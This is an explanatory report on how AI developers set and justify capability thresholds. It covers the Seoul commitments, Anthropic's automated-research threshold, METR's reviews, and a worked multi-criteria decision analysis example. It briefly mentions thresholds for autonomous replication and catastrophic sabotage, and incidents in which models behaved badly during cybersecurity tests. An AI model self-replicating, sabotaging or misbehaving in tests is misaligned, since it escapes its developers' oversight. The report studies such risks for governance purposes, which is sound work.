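# Setting and justifying AI capability thresholds with multi-criteria decision analysis

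## What is a capability threshold, and what would a formal method decide about it?

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards or further review. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will block such requests and protect the model's files against theft before releasing it. These thresholds are central to frontier safety policies, the rules that developers publish for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

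A threshold set too low burdens harmless models with safeguards and keeps useful models from people who would benefit, while one set too high means safeguards arrive after they are needed. Developers have nonetheless explained little about how they choose their thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concluded that companies had produced theirs "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

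Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria and combining the results by a stated rule. It is one way to choose a capability threshold and record the reasons for the choice. No company or regulator appears to have published a capability threshold set this way, so most of the evidence on how well MCDA works comes from other fields, and each use of that evidence requires an argument that it applies to AI.

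### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Their pledge, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes these as the thresholds at which such risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

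The pledge is voluntary and lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. It calls for "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and for input from trusted outsiders, including home governments, but prescribes no method for making the decision. Later laws have not filled that gap. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that the Seoul commitments, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 all call for risk assessment but largely leave its methods undefined.

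### Compute, capability and risk

Three quantities could serve as the trigger. The easiest to measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers can forecast that number before training starts. But compute is a crude guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers build capable models with less of it, and a large model may be harmless. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

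Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for this ability, and most frontier safety policies rely on such thresholds. But a capability causes harm only when someone uses it against a target, so Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks. The same hacking ability does less damage where defences are good or criminals cannot access the model.

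A risk threshold sets the limit directly, as an acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation guidance, for example, caps the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template for AI in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Choosing X and Y is hard, and finding out whether a given model exceeds the limit is harder, because engineers normally estimate failure rates from past incidents and AI has produced few of them.

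### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to state what society wants to avoid and capability thresholds to make day-to-day decisions. A company or, preferably, a regulator first defines how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's abilities through human actions to harm. They use these to look for the capability threshold, the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. The developer then tests its models for that capability and doesn't need to estimate the probability of catastrophe again at each release.

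Stating acceptable risk in deaths or dollars would let a company set its cyber and biology thresholds at the same level of risk. Without a common unit, one threshold may be far stricter than the other without anyone knowing. Fixing the acceptable risk beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk it found is tolerable. The approach is weakest in its risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues concede that these are unreliable for frontier AI and that a company with a product waiting to be released has a strong incentive to produce low ones. They answer the objection that people will never agree on an acceptable level of risk by arguing that companies already choose one implicitly each time they release a model.

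OpenAI's policy defines severe harm in terms of deaths and dollars, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues tried the procedure on cybercrime. For each type of attack they multiply the yearly number of attempts (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm a success does (h). They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and add up the differences:

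added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

A further multiplier represents how the developer releases the model. Open access through a public programming interface counts as 1, and access for vetted customers counts as less. The paper starts from a worldwide cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and uses its own illustrative judgements for most of the remaining values. On those numbers, a developer of a highly capable hacking model would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, where it refers to a single incident, so the comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges.

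They did not derive their proposed threshold from this calculation. They set the lowest trigger at the point where a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network from start to finish. No model released before 2026 had managed it. Of the models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This trigger would stand, they write, even if someone revised the harm figures. So although they deliberately tried to follow Koessler's approach, they set the threshold where the test results jumped and used the harm estimate to explain why the jump matters. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

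Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform, but not determine" where capability thresholds are set, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. They accept that a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its own limit permits and still keep it, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company distrusts the risk estimate. This is sensible advice, but it includes no rule for combining these considerations, so the procedure no longer settles where the threshold should be. A company that moved its threshold for convenience could give the same justification as one that moved it for good reasons.

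### Questions of fact and questions of value

Setting a threshold depends partly on questions of fact, such as how many more attacks would succeed if criminals had the model, and how much of the danger a given safeguard would remove. The answers may be very uncertain, but evidence can improve them. It also depends on value judgments, of which Koessler and colleagues list three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to act when all of these are uncertain. The last is a choice between two kinds of error. A cautious threshold will sometimes hold back a safe model, and a permissive one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. No measurement can establish how many safe models it is worth holding back to stop one dangerous one.

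The cyber calculation shows why the two should be kept apart. If the acceptable added harm drops from $1 billion to $500 million, the permitted exposure falls from 1.5 percent to about 0.74 percent. Keeping the limit at $1 billion but doubling the estimated worldwide cost of cybercrime to $1 trillion gives the same 0.74 percent, because the calculated harm scales with that estimate. Someone who saw only the final percentage could not tell whether the analysts had lowered the limit or raised the estimate, and an opponent would need quite different arguments to challenge each.

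Questions of fact and value judgements also call for different people. For a question of fact, a company wants the people who know most, and it can check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events occur. There is no similar check for a judgement that preserving legitimate research matters half as much as preventing a given number of deaths, because no later event will prove it mistaken. One can still ask whether the right people made it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make such judgements, and better incentives, since the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. Participants at an expert meeting during the AI Action Summit, summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also wanted civil society and the public involved. They warned that a numerical threshold can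 hide how much of it is value judgement.

The division between estimates and value judgements is not perfectly clean. Before anyone can estimate added harm, someone must decide whether to compare the new model with a world without AI or with one in which competitors' models are already available. The second baseline makes almost any new model look harmless, and Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could then justify being reckless on the ground that the others will be. Someone must also decide what period to consider. If only harm within twelve months counts, the estimate leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. These choices look technical but can greatly change the estimate, so they should be treated as value judgements that people can debate openly.

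### What the formal method consists of

MCDA starts from a list of options. For a capability threshold, these would be candidate thresholds, each paired with its safeguards. One might trigger when a model helps a trained biologist work faster, and another only when the model can help a novice through the whole process. The people responsible choose criteria, such as harm avoided, legitimate use preserved and cost of compliance. They score each option on each criterion, decide how much the differences between the options matter, and combine the results. They can also set a minimum on one criterion that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. The method takes the best available estimates as inputs and does not produce new facts about pathogens or hackers. The result shows which candidate fits those estimates and the stated priorities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems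 in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list MCDA among the techniques that developers could use for such choices, along with cost-benefit analysis and decision trees, and judge the suitability of all of them for frontier AI "largely untested".

Elicitation is the use of a set procedure to draw out people's estimates or value judgements. (AI researchers also use the word for getting a model to show its full abilities, which this report calls capability testing.) A procedure is necessary because simply asking an expert for a number invites guesswork and wishful thinking. Jackson and colleagues advise structured sessions under an experienced facilitator, and add that experts struggle to give informed answers without some earlier data to anchor them. Breaking up the question also helps. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with each stage of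 a biological attack, from the first idea to the release, so that none of them controls the total. Eliciting value judgements requires different questions, about which improvements people would give up to get others.

In a decision conference, the decision-makers, the experts and a facilitator with no stake in the outcome meet, usually for a day or more, and build the MCDA model together while an analyst displays it on a screen. When a score looks odd, the person who gave it can explain it immediately, and the group can change a number and see whether the preferred option changes. At an AI company, the head of biosecurity, the product managers and some outside scientists might build a single model of the threshold this way. It is an empirical question whether the process makes their judgements more dependable or only more similar.

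### Stability and accountability

"More dependable" can mean at least three things: the same people would reach the same threshold if they repeated the exercise months later, a different but equally qualified panel would reach it from the same evidence, or the threshold would hold under small changes in the scores and weights. Analysts check the third with sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see when the preferred option changes. All three are forms of stability, and a result can have one without the others. For example, a close-knit safety team may reproduce its own answer every time because its members share an assumption that a second panel would reject. A stable threshold can still be wrong. Models are improving quickly, and a threshold that stayed the same after the evidence had changed would be a bad sign.

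Accountability also has a weaker and a stronger sense. The Frontier Model Forum holds that setting thresholds in advance helps to create accountability, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing a test, before there are results. Advance commitment provides accountability in the weaker sense, because outsiders can see whether a company kept its word, but the threshold may still be badly chosen. In the stronger sense, a company is accountable for a threshold when it gives reasons that outsiders can check and contest. Outsiders need the estimates and the evidence behind them to check those reasons, and they also need the value judgements and the rule that combined these with the estimates to contest them.

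Full publication may be unwise where the evidence would describe how to build a weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but should still share those details with home governments or other trusted bodies. A regulator might then examine the whole record while the public sees the criteria, the weights and a summary of the estimates.

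## How do AI companies set and defend their thresholds now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe in some detail the abilities that require stronger safeguards, but they publish few reasons for setting their thresholds where they do. Anthropic has the fullest record. Its policy lists changes going back to 2023, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has twice reviewed the company's reports on the risks of automated AI research. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, although it judged that its newest released model had not.

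### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one when it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Notes to the policy roughly quantify these terms: the specialists number in the hundreds, the team has millions of dollars, and the harm is at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The remaining thresholds cover AI systems with enough access and independence to commit catastrophic sabotage, and systems that automate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI.

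OpenAI sets two levels for each danger it tracks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and has separate ones for misuse and for automated AI research.

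The companies use different numbers to address similar concerns about automated research. OpenAI's Critical level in 2025 was a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, and Anthropic also uses a doubling. The levels trigger different safeguards, so OpenAI's factor of five isn't necessarily laxer than the other companies' factor of two. None of these policies includes an argument for its factor.

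All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the risk reports in which the company makes that judgement. They also propose changes to the thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint board members. The board and the trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the danger anyway. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind gives the task to internal councils.

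OpenAI has published criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria explain why biological weapons are on the list, but they don't establish how much help to a novice is too much.

Anthropic's list of changes reveals more about individual thresholds. The 2023 policy had one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later, Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. It explained that it had wanted "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and that it no longer thought this level of ability required stronger safeguards. The explanation is candid and reasonable for a provisional threshold, but it also means that for a year the threshold had little basis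 beyond the company's wish to have one.

Anthropic gave less explanation for a more recent change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published in February, applied the higher weapons threshold to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The company has since lowered the harm to a level comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. It has also replaced "significantly help" with the ability to substitute for world-leading specialists, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach. In its list of changes, Anthropic says it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". Outsiders can't tell from that phrase whether the company had learned something about how people develop weapons or had changed its mind about how much harm to accept.

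Exactly where this line is placed has practical effects. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judged that the model had passed the lower weapons threshold and fell short of the higher one, "with some uncertainty". It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner than anyone has planned for. Anthropic added a threshold for this kind of automation in 2024 and has revised it several times.

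| Version | What would meet the threshold | Reason Anthropic gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks, and might be an early sign of automation in other fields |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: full automation of entry-level AI research, and dramatic acceleration of effective scaling | To clarify which abilities need safeguards beyond the existing standard |
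| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | AI research suits current systems and is easier to assess than other fields |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A revised working definition | To match the company's "underlying intent" better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or a doubling of the pace of progress linked to automation | To settle how the threshold applies when overall progress is steady or slowing |

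"Effective scaling" in the 2025 version refers to the growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency taken together.

Under version 3.4, AI models meet the threshold by replacement if they could do the work of the entire research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The alternative, dramatic acceleration, requires two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Because this progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, the improvement would be 81-fold.

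Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant contributions from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions. This wording is probably stricter than the 2018–2024 comparison in version 3.0, because a company's fastest sustained progress will normally exceed its long-term average. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

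Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. After some months at the faster pace, the easy discoveries have been made, and she estimates that labour would have to speed up around ten times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and it relies on a simple economic model. But if she is even roughly right, a threshold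 set at doubled research productivity would have given a far earlier warning than the one Anthropic chose.

The policy defines its numbers but doesn't justify them. It may use three generations of models to keep a brief spurt from counting as the baseline, and the cost limit may be meant to exclude systems too expensive to replace anyone. But those reasons wouldn't explain why the figures are three and five instead of two and ten. The policy also doesn't explain why progress should double, when a factor of 1.5 would give more time to prepare but cause more false alarms. An analyst trying to contest the threshold would first have to reconstruct the argument for it.

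Anthropic gave its most substantial explanation for the July revision. Suppose AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays flat. The company decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI produces better AI at an increasing rate, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Excluding the flat case makes sense given that aim, but someone more worried about humans losing track of how a company builds its models would want to include it, since AI would be doing much of the work there too. The revision therefore reflects a choice about which danger the threshold is for. The company made that choice one week before July 15, the date on which METR would later ask whether the threshold had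 been crossed.

### METR's reviews and the November determination

METR had already challenged the reasoning behind an earlier judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's less capable models, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Most of the company's tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to be informative, and the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Employees who use a model every day know things that no benchmark measures, but their employer has a stake in the answer, and 16 people is a small sample for a claim about catastrophic risk.

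Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In the public version, it put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR read the unredacted version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

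The dispute was over a very small difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". With the ninefold baseline in the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference in AI progress too small for anyone to measure. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

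Better measurement would not have removed all of the disagreement. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had started for reasons other than AI, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it. It is unclear whether an acceleration that AI sustains but did not start should count. The policy also uses two standards of proof, referring first to acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation, and then only to whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. Two reviewers who agreed on every figure could reach opposite conclusions by relying on different words.

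On the same day, METR published a wider study of the company's progress up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the result that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The public part of the evidence came largely from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The steady acceleration is visible only when internal models are included, so outsiders depend on the company for the data that would show whether it has crossed a threshold. Cotra read the study together with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

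Her conclusion is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public can therefore learn what a well-informed outsider thinks, but can't see how the data led to that view.

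Anthropic made its own announcement in the documents for its planned share offering, which Zinner compared version by version. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its "overall rate of progress" and the future models it expected, not on its observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

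One day before that filing, Anthropic had released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", or that it was close to replacing the research staff. METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The filing and the system card are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration, and the acceleration test concerns the pace of progress across models, so no single model has to pass.

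Counting expectations is reasonable because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend would add safeguards late. But the policy does not limit how far ahead the company may look. A developer that believed automated research was inevitable could have declared the threshold met years ago, while one reluctant to do so could wait for observed results. The filing omits which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when, and the company's redactions covered forecasts for future models. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously here, declaring the threshold met before it judged that any released model required the declaration, but the same wording would have allowed it to wait.

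Meeting the threshold has milder consequences than it once would have. Until February 2026 Anthropic had a general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy it plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It must also get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

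### Written arguments in place of preset tests

The companies argue for judgement over fixed rules largely from experience. Anthropic's 2023 policy set numbers for its testing, including the share of compute to spend on drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold safety margin before a dangerous level. The company dropped both in 2024. Anthropic explained that new research had made specific methods obsolete and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise margin. Tests chosen in advance might miss a new danger, or might stop a model well short of the ability that was worrying. The most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

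The replacement resembles a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries use safety cases for complex systems that no single test can cover. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Since February 2026, the company has also applied this approach to safeguards. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that, for example, individual users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It no longer lists the controls that future models will need.

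An argument can combine test results, staff experience and facts about safeguards, and reviewers can challenge any part of it. Because Anthropic's February report set out its argument, METR could explain why the evidence didn't support the conclusion. METR would have had little to dispute if Anthropic had published only a pass mark. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report after their exchange.

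The weakness is the word "strong". Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks independent bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the company writes the argument and its own executives judge it, often after the test results are in and with a release waiting. A test set in advance makes it harder for them to talk themselves into a convenient answer.

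Safety cases also leave open at what level of capability a developer must produce one, and how much remaining risk it may allow. Both decisions involve the same value judgements as setting a threshold. A formal method for setting thresholds could therefore work alongside safety cases by determining when one is required and what it has to show.

### Capability as a proxy for risk

METR found that risk from the July models was low, although they might have crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low. Knowing that a model has crossed a capability threshold is therefore not enough to tell how dangerous it is.

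Risk can also rise when no model crosses a capability threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its September system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models behaved badly during cybersecurity tests. These incidents were evidence of what the models were inclined to do, which a threshold based only on ability would miss.

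The same system card has a clearer example in Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic restricts direct access to the more permissive Mythos to vetted people and organisations. Their underlying abilities are identical, so both products fall on the same side of a capability threshold, but which is more dangerous depends on how well the blocks and the vetting work.

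Anthropic has partly addressed this criticism. Its policy has a column headed "capability or usage threshold", and its sabotage threshold depends on what a system can do, what it can access, and how heavily people rely on it. The criticism applies most strongly to policies that specify only an ability, and less to those that also specify safeguards and access.

### Outside scores for the policies

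In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria that drew on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. One of the most common failings was that companies generally had not put a number on their risk tolerance, the stated limit on the risk they would accept. SaferAI calculated that a company could score 52 percent by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve policies.

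Scoring on weighted criteria is similar to MCDA but simpler, and it lets readers compare long, dissimilar documents. The totals depend on SaferAI's choice of weights, and a company that sets no risk tolerance can partly make up for it with good marks for governance. SaferAI also rates how well a policy is constructed, not whether its thresholds are in the right place. To use the method to place a threshold, a company would have to score several possible positions for it.

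## How does multi-criteria analysis arrive at a threshold?

A company could use MCDA to set a capability threshold in two ways. It could list several candidate thresholds, score each on the consequences of adopting it, and choose the one with the highest total. Alternatively, it could have testers rate each model's ability at several tasks, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed, and apply stronger safeguards to any model whose weighted total exceeded a cut-off.

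Scoring models is closer to what testers already do, but if a model totals 62, someone still has to explain why the cut-off is 60. The total can also hide important differences. A model that scores 90 on planning, 90 on troubleshooting and 0 on obtaining materials has the same average as one that scores 60 on all three, but an attacker who already has the materials would get far more help from the first model. And because models arrive one at a time, the company can't define 0 and 100 as the worst and best of the current group. It needs fixed scales. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials from the UK Department for Communities and Local Government, recommends them for options that people judge one after another. A score of 0 could mean no more help than a search engine gives, and 100 the help of an expert in the room.

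Comparing candidate thresholds is a direct way to decide where the line should go. An invented example with three candidates and four criteria is enough to show the whole method.

### Options and criteria

Suppose a company is choosing among three possible capability thresholds for biological weapons. A model crosses the early threshold when it measurably speeds up the work of trained biologists, the middle one when it gives novices substantial help with the hardest steps, and the late one when it can guide a novice through the whole process. All three trigger the same safeguards, so they differ only in when those safeguards start.

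MCDA can only find the best option on the list, so a poor list produces a poor threshold. The manual from the Department for Communities and Local Government advises analysts to keep adding options as they learn more. It describes a workshop at ICL, a British computer company, where managers wanted to cancel a project and its developers wanted to finish it. The first analysis confirmed that the two sides were irreconcilable. After reflecting overnight, the participants devised new options and eventually agreed on a joint venture and partial sale. A team choosing an AI threshold might add a two-stage option, with closer monitoring at the early point and full safeguards at the middle one.

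The company in the example uses four criteria: harm avoided, legitimate use preserved, reliable measurement and low cost. Reliable measurement means how dependably tests can establish that a model has crossed the threshold. Real analyses typically have between six and twenty criteria, according to the manual. It is easy to count the same thing twice, so it helps to keep asking why each criterion matters. Reliable measurement matters because bad tests let dangerous models through and hold back harmless ones, but the criteria for harm and legitimate use may already cover both problems. The group can check by imagining two thresholds that differ only in how easy they are to measure. If nobody prefers the more measurable one, the group should drop the criterion. If someone does prefer it, perhaps because outsiders could then check the company's claims, that is a separate reason to keep the criterion.

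### From estimates to scores

For each candidate threshold, experts first estimate what would happen, in whatever units suit the criterion. A value function converts these estimates into scores from 0 to 100, where 0 is the worst level among the options and 100 is the best. This keeps the factual estimate separate from the judgement of how good the outcome is. If experts expected the early threshold to prevent 1,000 more deaths than the late one, and the middle threshold to prevent 700 more than the late one, a straight-line value function would score the early threshold 100 on harm avoided, the middle one 70 and the late one 0.

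Value functions can also be curved. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a crisis centre where raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To find the curve, a facilitator asks which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best. That level scores 50, and asking the same question about each half gives the levels that score 25 and 75.

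When a criterion has no natural unit, people can use direct rating, placing each option on the 0–100 scale by judgement alone. The company would probably have to rate reliable measurement this way. Direct rating is quick, but it mixes the estimate with the value judgement, so a later reader can't tell which one produced a low score. The Department for Communities and Local Government adds that the best-qualified raters sometimes have a stake in the result, and recommends varying their scores later to see whether any bias could have changed the outcome.

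The late threshold scores 0 because it would prevent the least harm of the three, though it could still prevent some. As on the Celsius scale, 0 is a convenient reference point, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't. A temperature of 20 degrees is 10 degrees warmer than 10, but it isn't twice as hot.

An ordinary value function also ignores attitudes to risk. If the function is a straight line, a threshold certain to prevent 700 deaths gets the same score as one with a 70 percent chance of preventing 1,000 and a 30 percent chance of preventing none. Many people would not consider these equally good. For decisions with severe consequences, the Government Analysis Function suggests replacing value functions with utility functions, which analysts derive by asking people to choose between gambles and certain outcomes. This takes more time and specialist help, but a company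 worried about rare catastrophes would have good reason to do it.

### Swing weights and the total

The scores on different criteria aren't yet comparable, because 10 points of harm avoided may matter far more than 10 points of cost. Swing weights put them on a common scale. The facilitator asks the group to imagine a threshold at the worst level on all four criteria and to pick the criterion they would most like to raise to its best level. In the example they choose harm avoided, which gets 100 points. They judge raising legitimate use from worst to best to be worth half as much, so it gets 50, and they give reliable measurement 30 and low cost 20. Dividing each number of points by the total, 200, gives weights that add up to 1.

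The total for each option is its weighted average score:

V = Σ w × v

where v is the option's score on a criterion, w is that criterion's weight, and the sum runs over all the criteria.

| Criterion | Swing points | Weight | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm avoided | 100 | .50 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Legitimate use preserved | 50 | .25 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Reliable measurement | 30 | .15 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
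| Low cost | 20 | .10 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 1.00 | 57.5 | 70 | 35 |

The middle threshold wins with 35 points from harm avoided, 15 each from legitimate use and reliable measurement, and 5 from low cost.

Novices often skip the question about improvements and ask how important each criterion is. The Government Analysis Function considers this invalid, because a criterion such as safety will receive a large weight even when the options barely differ on it. A weight has to reflect both how much the options differ and how much people care about the difference.

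Suppose the company drops the late threshold as reckless and the analyst resets the scales to cover the two that remain. The early threshold now scores 100 on harm avoided and 0 on everything else, and the middle one scores the reverse. With the old weights each totals 50, so the middle threshold has lost its lead although neither candidate has changed. The old weights are wrong because the new harm scale covers only what used to be 70 to 100, which makes its swing worth 30 points instead of 100. Shrinking the swings of the other three criteria to match their new scales gives 30, 15 and 10. When the four weights are rescaled to total 100, the middle threshold wins again by 64.7 to 35.3.

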